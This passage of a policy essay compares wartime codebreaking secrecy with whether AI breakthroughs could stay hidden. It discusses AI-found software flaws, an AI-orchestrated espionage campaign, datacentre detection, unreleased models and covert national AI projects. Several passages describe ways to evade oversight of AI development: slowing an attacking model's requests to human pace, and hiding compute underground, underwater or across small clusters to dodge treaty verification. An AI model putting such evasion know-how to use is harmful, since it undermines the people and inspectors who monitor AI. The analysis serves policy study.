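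The dispute affects timing less than the headlines suggested. With S = 0.2, the threshold in the worked example is 4 using RAND's figure and 3 using a yearly loss of 15 to 20 percent.

### What AI changed by 2026

AI models have made software flaws much easier to find. In *SoK*, a survey of evidence on AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 public records of new flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Reports of the long-lived flaws that a secret stockpile depends on also rose. Where the age of the code was known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

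If the risk to a secret flaw grew in the same proportion, RAND's 5.7 percent a year would become roughly 30 to 48 percent. This is a rough guess, because Lbath and colleagues knew the age of the code for only a small share of the records outside the Linux kernel. Few records include the tool used for the discovery, so AI's share of the increase is also uncertain. With P = 0.6, which means a 40 percent yearly risk and is within that range, the threshold in the worked example falls from 4 to 2 and the value from 5.2 to 4.4.

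Programmers who receive the reports provide more direct evidence. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people were reporting maybe a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once. This is one developer's impression and not a yearly rate, but it is well above the 12.7 percent in the Harvard data. In the same discussion, Tarreau argued that embargoes (keeping a flaw secret while developers prepare a fix) now harm security, because anyone determined enough could find the same flaw with a small model.

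In October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, within six weeks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes for two critical PHP flaws came out. One of these flaws was known before AI companies reviewed them in August 2026. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) traces it to a security audit in 2024, after which PHP's developers could not agree on a fix. The AI companies' review made the developers take both flaws seriously.

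Better tools may not permanently empty an agency's stockpile of hidden flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models hidden flaws as a pool that new code keeps refilling, so an agency can replace the ones it loses. Each replacement will probably not last as long, however, because rivals have similar tools. Lbath and colleagues report that, on twelve security benchmarks, models anyone can download reach the scores of the leading closed models about eight months later.

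Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more effort spent on finding flaws would lower persistence and lead owners to use their exploits sooner. The evidence for lower persistence is fairly good, but evidence of earlier use is missing. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first listed attack had not noticeably shortened. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses other data and finds a steep fall in that time, but most of it came between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could do such work. Both studies measure from the day a flaw becomes public, while the prediction concerns how long an owner waits after finding a flaw in secret, which public records rarely show.

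### What the model leaves out

Axelrod and Iliev treat S, the chance that a secret survives one use, as fixed, so a tenth use is no riskier than the first. In practice suspicion builds up, as it could have when the British caught the *Bismarck*'s supply ships one after another. With S fixed at 0.9, a secret has a 48 percent chance of surviving seven uses, but that chance drops to about 2 percent if S starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 after each use.

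The model also lets only one player make choices. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller version would let each side hold secrets against the other. A rival that expects an attack in a crisis might change its ciphers just before the crisis, which would lower persistence when the stakes were highest. An attack can also change the stakes by provoking retaliation or setting a precedent.

The formula also omits a risk that arises when both sides rely on the same software or cipher. An agency that hides a flaw in a shared system leaves its own country exposed to anyone who rediscovers it. The formula counts rediscovery only as the loss of a resource, so it overstates the value of secrecy.

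Owners also have to guess S and P, and Axelrod expected leaders to be overconfident about predicting a rival just when the stakes were large. Owners may not know whether they still have the advantage. A victim that discovers its cipher has been broken can keep using it to send false messages, much as the British sent false reports through German spies they had caught. The codebreakers would still be able to read the traffic and would see no sign of a change.

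## Reading a rival's messages compared with using an AI system

A codebreaking service could read every message it intercepted without alerting its rival. One objection to the comparison with AI is that this kept codebreaking secret, whereas most gains from AI require visible action, such as breaking into a network, building a weapon or selling a product.

### Acting on a secret advantage

The objection overstates how passive codebreaking was, because most decrypts were useless until somebody acted on them. Allied convoys turned away from lines of U-boats, American carriers waited near Midway, and American fighters flew far from their base to intercept Yamamoto's aircraft. The Germans and Japanese saw these effects but misjudged the cause. The use of decrypts was harder to detect in diplomacy. When Yardley's office learned how much Japan would concede at the Washington naval conference, the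 Japanese delegates saw only that the American negotiators kept pressing.

An AI advance could therefore stay hidden even if its effects were visible, as long as the rival had another believable explanation, which the government hiding the advance can supply. Joseph and Malis (2025) argue in *Cover Stories* that people infer covert action from circumstantial evidence, so a government may add a public action that achieves little in order to explain the result. Their main example is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala. Allied reconnaissance flights gave Ultra similar cover. A government whose AI had found a better way to detect submarines could announce an ordinary sonar programme to explain its success.

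Some uses of AI are also nearly passive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Using a better AI system to sort through them could be "relatively invisible to adversaries". He contrasted this with filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, which rivals would see in time to respond.

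Planning is another candidate. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, moves that look attractive unless a planner thinks far enough ahead. Suppose moving an army's supply depots helps it through the next five decisions but leaves it cut off at the sixth. A staff that can reliably plan no more than five decisions ahead will see only the benefit. An opponent whose AI can plan seven ahead could tempt the staff into the move, and the losing side would probably blame bad luck or its own judgement. The advantage would also appear abruptly, because planning four or five decisions ahead isn't enough to set this trap. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes opponents are more predictable than they really are.

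Cryptanalysis is the use of AI that most closely matches past secret codebreaking, because an agency could apply it to messages it had already copied and leave no sign.

### What a rival would see and what it would blame

How well an AI advance stays hidden depends largely on what else could explain its effects. The following judgements are rough.

| Use of AI | What a rival could observe | What it might blame instead | Could it trace the effect to an AI advance? |
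|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research | Little, until the results leave the laboratory | More staff or computing power | Probably not at first |
| Intelligence analysis | Unusually well-informed decisions | Spies, leaks or better satellites | Probably not |
| Cyber operations | Intrusions and the code they leave behind | Skilled human hackers | It might detect the use of AI, but rarely a new advance |
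| New weapons | Tests, factories and deployment | Good engineering or stolen designs | Perhaps, if several fields advanced at once |
| Commercial products | The product itself | Very little | Yes, though the method could stay secret |

Research has usually needed many people and a lot of money, and Pruet and colleagues note that this let rivals see some of each other's progress. If AI did more of the work, rivals would lose some of their usual warning signs, although new ones might appear. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that other countries will try to keep secret any breakthrough that gives them a strategic advantage.

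In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign against about thirty companies and government agencies, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool for 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the campaign's peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its model. A state running its own model would have no outside company watching, and could slow its requests to a human pace.

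In the other case, criminals planned to use a secret flaw to get past two-factor login on a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code contained many explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score, all of which a more careful attacker could have removed. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* says this was probably not the first such exploit, so investigators may have mistaken earlier ones for human work.

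In both cases investigators detected the use of AI. Neither investigation showed that the attackers had a better model than everyone else, which is what a rival government would most want to know.

A new weapon is harder to hide than a decrypted message, but the rival may not learn how its designers arrived at it. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. A rival that saw one remarkable sensor could credit a talented team, but it would have more trouble explaining sudden progress in sensors, materials and batteries at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so a large advance might well show up in several fields, whereas a broken cipher helped its readers only with subjects the enemy wrote about.

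A company that sells its advance reveals it to everyone. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any government can read such results or pay to use a released model. But the company may also have a stronger unreleased model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found the undisclosed weaknesses of 2026.

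### When the rival finds out

A broken cipher is useful to the codebreaker only while its users keep trusting it. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) call such advantages "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it, a method of disabling missiles through a hidden flaw may stop working once the enemy learns of the flaw and fixes it.

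An AI system is more like the tank, because it can still write software and design materials after a rival hears about it. The rival can try to copy, steal or sabotage the system, but cannot make it useless by changing a codebook.

Many of the things an AI system produces, such as secret software flaws, are much more fragile. AI might also help find nuclear missile launchers that move by road, but Nikita Lalwani, who was interviewed with Winter-Levy, listed simple countermeasures such as decoys and netting over the roads. Winter-Levy added that launchers could drive faster. A rival that knew about the system would have more reason to take these countermeasures.

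The AI system is therefore more like a whole codebreaking organisation, and each flaw it finds is like a single broken cipher. The Americans kept their skills and machines each time Japan issued new JN-25 books, and an AI developer that loses one secret flaw can likewise look for another.

Because the AI system would still work after a rival learned of it, its owner might gain by revealing it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study this choice for military secrets in general. A state is more likely to reveal a capability when it has other ways of doing the same job, and when its rival would struggle to respond. A state with a unique capability that the rival could easily counter should keep it secret.

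Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s it gave the United States a rare source of warning about Soviet plans for war. American officials guarded it closely for that reason and because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said that a spy ring led by John Walker, of the US Navy, gave the secret to Moscow while the public still knew nothing. He said the Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them.

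The Americans later recovered some of this ability. By the 1980s they were confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines, and admirals testified to Congress about tracking Soviet submarines. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

Green and Long's 2017 article gives the example of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The Reagan administration then released American recordings of Soviet air defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to listen in was useful but not unique, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets. Ultra was far harder to replace, and Germany could have stopped the Allies from reading its messages by making modest changes to Enigma.

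Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competition, when it can influence what the rival builds. In a major war, he expects a state to just use what it has. In a crisis, a rival might back down, repair the weakness it has now learned about, and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for revealing capabilities in crises, for example to substitute for military action or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

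There are several reasons to reveal a lead in AI. Doing so could deter an attack or attract allies. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival with an incomplete picture of a new capability may waste money defending against it. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which states may miscalculate because nobody is sure what others can do.

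But frightening a rival can be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. It adds that policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction, which would make such a war less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may fear for their countries' survival if the United States alone has powerful AI. Revealing an advance may also prompt rivals to look for it, as the warning about the 2026 weaknesses could.

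These reasons are stronger for some leads than for others. A company with a moderately better model can make money by showing it, but a state with a sudden and enormous lead risks much more by revealing it, because its rivals would have the strongest motive to attack before it could use the lead. So the incentive to hide a lead is probably greatest in the case that most worries people who cite the codebreaking precedent.

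An owner can also reveal part of a secret. Responding to Green and Long in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) suggests showing what a weapon can do while withholding the technical details. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked but feeding them false information about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

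AI developers can disclose part of their work more easily than codebreakers could. When Anthropic published Mythos's attack on HAWK, cryptographers could check the attack without learning how Anthropic had trained the model. A codebreaking service had no equally safe way to prove its skill, because releasing a genuine decrypt would have shown the enemy which cipher to replace.

### Knowing that it works

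Codebreakers could check their success in private, because a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. Seven random letters have a 1 in 26⁷ chance, or about 1 in 8 billion, of spelling one particular word, and about a 1 in 800,000 chance of spelling any of 10,000 seven-letter words. Trying all 17,576 keys of the toy cipher on a seven-letter message would produce a false word only about 2 percent of the time, and far less often with a longer message.

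Codebreakers could confirm the text of a message but not always its meaning. Rochefort's team needed the false report of a water shortage to confirm that "AF" meant Midway. The test involved the enemy, so a suspicious Japanese officer might have wondered why the Americans had sent such news uncoded.

Offensive uses of AI need such tests much more often. Winter-Levy gave the example of malware meant to disable a rival's nuclear command networks. Testing it on the real networks could look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to build a copy to test it on. The copy could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the rival's best-protected systems. The attacker might also need to stay inside the real networks for a long time, which would give the defenders more chances to notice the intrusion.

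A small error in such tests can lead to a large error in the estimated chance of success. Suppose a state wants to destroy 100 mobile launchers at once, and its AI has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If decoys lower the chance for each launcher to 90 percent, the chance of finding them all falls to about 1 in 38,000. Exercises against the state's own launchers might not reveal which figure was right. Codebreaking did not have to be perfect, and Bletchley Park was extremely useful even though it left many messages unread.

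Testing an attack is easier when the attacker can get the same software as the target. Google's researchers found state-linked hackers experimenting with AI tools on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them. Such tests can be run without outsiders seeing them. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A simulated network measures general skill well, but it cannot show whether an attack will work on a particular network whose layout and defences the attacker does not know.

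Secrecy also hinders practice. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform worse than expected in battle if its users have never trained with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe American war games in which secret programmes appeared only as what one participant called "magic pixie dust". Players had to assume that the programmes worked without learning what they were. Ultra's readers had better reason to trust their source, because they could compare months of decrypts with what the Germans then did.

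Analysts could build a similar record for an AI system's intelligence reports without alerting anyone, by comparing the reports with later satellite images. But the record would be only as reliable as the images, and a decoy that fooled the AI might also fool the analysts.

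## Whether an AI breakthrough could stay hidden as a broken cipher did

A government could learn about a rival's AI breakthrough in much the same ways Germany could have learned about Ultra: from the facilities behind it, its effects or people who knew about it, or by making the same discovery. Large datacentres are hard to hide, but they reveal little about the methods used inside them.

### What a datacentre gives away

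Satellites can pick out a large datacentre mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape detection by outsiders. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program that searches satellite images found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

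An observer who finds a datacentre still has to guess what it is used for. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders had underestimated how good Anthropic's methods were, even though they could test the models themselves. They would probably do worse with a programme that released nothing.

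The last column of this table shows how long 10²⁶ operations would take at sites of different sizes if each chip achieved 40 percent of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The other columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | Can satellites identify the site if nobody disguises it? | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Yes | 1 month |
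| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Rarely | 8 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No | 79 years |

A site near the smallest size that satellites reliably detect could thus have trained most of the Claude models of 2026 in under a year, if its owner had known Anthropic's methods. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability will probably keep falling. If it halves about every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, it will fall tenfold in about 27 months, and the 10-month job for 10,000 chips will need only 1,000. By then the leading models would be well ahead of anything the hidden site could produce. That would be some reassurance if the danger came from being ahead of everyone else,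 but little if it came from reaching a certain level of ability.

Better methods still take computing power to find and use, which is the main reason to doubt that algorithmic progress makes datacentres irrelevant. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods barely help in small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A researcher with only a few chips might discard it. The finished system also needs chips to run, and a great many to run thousands of copies at once. It is unclear how much a shortage of chips would slow a secret project because, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how far computing power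 limits research on the most advanced models.

A determined state could also disguise its sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater datacentre could support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain and easier to build unnoticed, though perhaps easier to find once built. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce about as much. A state might therefore keep the site off the grid. It could also spread training over many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing problem for inspectors. Koopmanschap and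 Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents but can't rule out hidden sites of that size.

Counting chips is another way to look for hidden datacentres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings housing only 15 percent. They expect most of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

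Estimates of chip smuggling show how imprecise such counts can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press reports provide evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders know that smuggling took place on a huge scale, but their high estimate is more than five times their low one. Many of the chips may be in ordinary commercial datacentres, so these figures do not show that China has a secret project.

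### Models that only their makers can use

An AI model that stays inside a company may have no visible effects. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Until OpenAI chose to publish them, outsiders could not judge what the model could do.

Anthropic also had unreleased models that year. Kaplan's charts included three, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. The August model had existed for more than three months before Anthropic published its scores on 4 December.

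OpenAI's training figures provide evidence that an advance can stay hidden for longer. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, used them to estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI had thus kept a large acceleration in its pretraining from the public for most of a year, while it was selling models.

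It is less clear how much a rival would have missed by not knowing this. METR's measures of what the models could do had not accelerated to the same extent. Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to a model's final ability, because later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can add a great deal. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a spy who stole only the loss figures could have ranked some of these models in the wrong order.

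Companies often end this kind of secrecy themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response less than two weeks later. Neither company had to disclose its figures, and a rival cannot count on the next company to do so.

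Once a company releases a model, outsiders can look for signs of a hidden advance. Scher's list of ways to police a ban on AI research includes testing models for unexplained gains in ability. If a model performed much better than its known methods and computing power could explain, that would suggest its makers had found something new. Outsiders cannot test a model that only its makers can run.

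### Leaks, spies and copied answers

Leaks have revealed the existence of unreleased models, but much less about how they work. Claude Mythos became publicly known in 2026 before Anthropic announced it. That November, employees of leading AI companies were alarmed by unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models they considered too powerful to release, according to a report relayed by Morales (2026) in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. This was ten days before Anthropic published its charts.

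Unlike a broken cipher, Mythos stayed just as useful after everyone knew about it, but Anthropic's rivals gained a reason to steal it. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China could not try Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that AI companies were even more attractive targets because they had a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities.

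Spies have already taken technical secrets about AI. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI infrastructure, including the design of its chips, for companies linked to the Chinese state. The FBI called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the opinion site Splice Today. A single employee can give away a great deal, as John Cairncross did at Bletchley Park. The number of convictions is a poor guide to the number of spies, since successful spies aren't tried.

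AI may make human spies more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap and flood the world with noise and false information, which will increase the need for people who can say what is true. Spies would also have few people to watch, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. He suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as an American programme for reporting financial crime does, having paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

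Both ideas depend on humans continuing to do the research. If AI systems take over most of it, fewer people will know the secret. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, though he expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring the AI systems closely.

Open publications can reveal a lot about a country's researchers. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a "watchboard" that would use public sources to track who in China is working towards general AI, and how. The watchboard would be most useful for following broad lines of research, because scientists on a secret project can stop publishing.

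Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, training one model on another's answers. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood cited an OpenAI memo that accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to do this. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such attacks, according to *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

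With enough answers from a good AI model, a rival company can train another model to do similar work, even if nobody there understands how the original was trained. Codebreaking had no close equivalent to this process, called distillation. From the decrypts that Cairncross passed to Moscow, the Soviets learned what German commanders had written, but not how to solve the next message. Distillation requires a rival to be able to query the model, so it threatens the advances a company sells much more than those it keeps to itself.

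### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek closed most of the gap with R1, before most American companies had publicly matched OpenAI's advance. DeepSeek may not have done this entirely independently. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that OpenAI found evidence of distillation.

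Later estimates of the gap also run to months. Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Lbath and colleagues put the gap for downloadable models on security tests at about eight months, and one estimate in the dispute over cryptography research was only 90 days. Anthropic, which would benefit from such policies, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. Even the upper figure is much shorter than the twelve years Germany went without discovering that Enigma had been broken.

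These gaps are mostly between released models, so they leave out the time a company keeps a model private. Suppose an American company uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one seven months after that release. The Chinese company was eleven months behind if it released its model at once, but seven if it also waited four months. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China commission, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He was recommending a cautious assumption and did not describe any hidden model.

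A release also gives rivals a hint by showing that something is possible and letting them test how well it works. Without that hint, they could take longer to rediscover the method. Outsiders took at least sixteen years to find differential cryptanalysis, but few of them were looking. Today several well-funded laboratories are working on the same problems. Anthropic and OpenAI found their undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, though perhaps not the same ones. A company that keeps an AI method entirely secret might therefore stay ahead for longer than the gaps between released models suggest, but a ten-year lead seems very unlikely while so many capable people are looking.

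### Estimates for a covert national project

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal in 2029 in which the United States and China make their AI research public, monitor each other's chips and delay superhuman AI until 2040. It also estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. It gives this range an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure.

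In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of that total goes to AI research, so the open projects together have 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large datacentres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

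Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 raised doubts about this reasoning. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that unmonitored chips might soon be enough for dangerous models, or might be already. Another user thought covert projects would be easier than the scenario assumed. A third, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing power dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this to about 10²⁶, though matching later models would take more.

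Under the assumptions in the table above, 500,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The scenario's covert project would therefore be far behind the open projects of 2029, but it could repeat the training of most 2026 Claude models in less than a week each. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether models of that strength are dangerous when held secretly, and comparing the project's computing power with the world's total cannot settle that.

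The scenario estimates how many chips China could hide, but not the probability that a particular project would be discovered. One participant in an online debate about the plan put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, in a world where the great powers had already begun dismantling the chip industry. This was a personal judgement with no model behind it. Both estimates assume an international agreement with strict controls, so neither applies directly to a secret project today, when no inspectors are looking for one. Larsen (2026) acknowledged in *Plan A* that many members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remained very uncertain.

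People who expect a hidden project to be detected or to fall behind usually have a large project in mind, while those who doubt it are often thinking of a smaller one or of the research itself. Scher, for example, was concerned with experiments that need only eight H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten fall between the two, since they expect most undisguised sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be found and many smaller ones to be missed. These positions are largely compatible, because a government could miss the discovery of a method and still notice the datacentre an enemy built to exploit it.

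Few of these writers rely on codebreaking. Scher compares covert AI research with past secret weapons programmes, and thinks AI research looks harder to detect. Pruet and colleagues come closest to relying on codebreaking, with an example from GCHQ in their OpenAI paper. But they suggest that the nearest historical parallel to AI may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together and forced governments to rethink their security.

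### Companies and closed state programmes

Most of the evidence about hidden AI models comes from American companies, which struggle to keep secrets for long. They need customers, who can test their products. Their employees talk to reporters, and their scientists sometimes publish internal figures to influence policy. The companies can keep a training method secret for longer than they can hide what a model does, because people can't learn how a model was trained by using it or looking at its test scores.

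A closed state programme would have no customers, so outsiders could not distil its model or test it for unexplained gains. It could put its chips in military buildings and punish employees who talked. Bletchley Park had similar advantages, and Germany learned nothing useful from its staff. But the Soviet Union had a source there, so a state programme that stays hidden from one rival may still be known to another.

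Secrecy would also make a state programme harder to run. It would have no sales to help pay for its chips, and fewer outsiders to find its mistakes. It would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, and foreign intelligence services might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing. A Chinese programme would also be short of chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. A very large secret project would therefore take chips that China's AI companies badly need.

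The distinction between a company and a state programme is less clear in the United States, where the strongest models belong to companies that sometimes consult the government about what to keep secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. If the government asked a company to keep a model private, the company could stop selling access to it and keep its existing datacentres, so satellite images would show nothing new. Foreign governments might still notice that an expected release never came, but companies also delay releases for commercial and safety reasons.

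China could start a small secret programme without building much. At the median estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents are about 1.5 percent of the computing power smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. If Chinese researchers had methods as good as Anthropic's, 10,000 would be enough to train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026 in about ten months. The programme would depend mainly on finding or stealing those methods, and satellites would do little to show whether it had succeeded.
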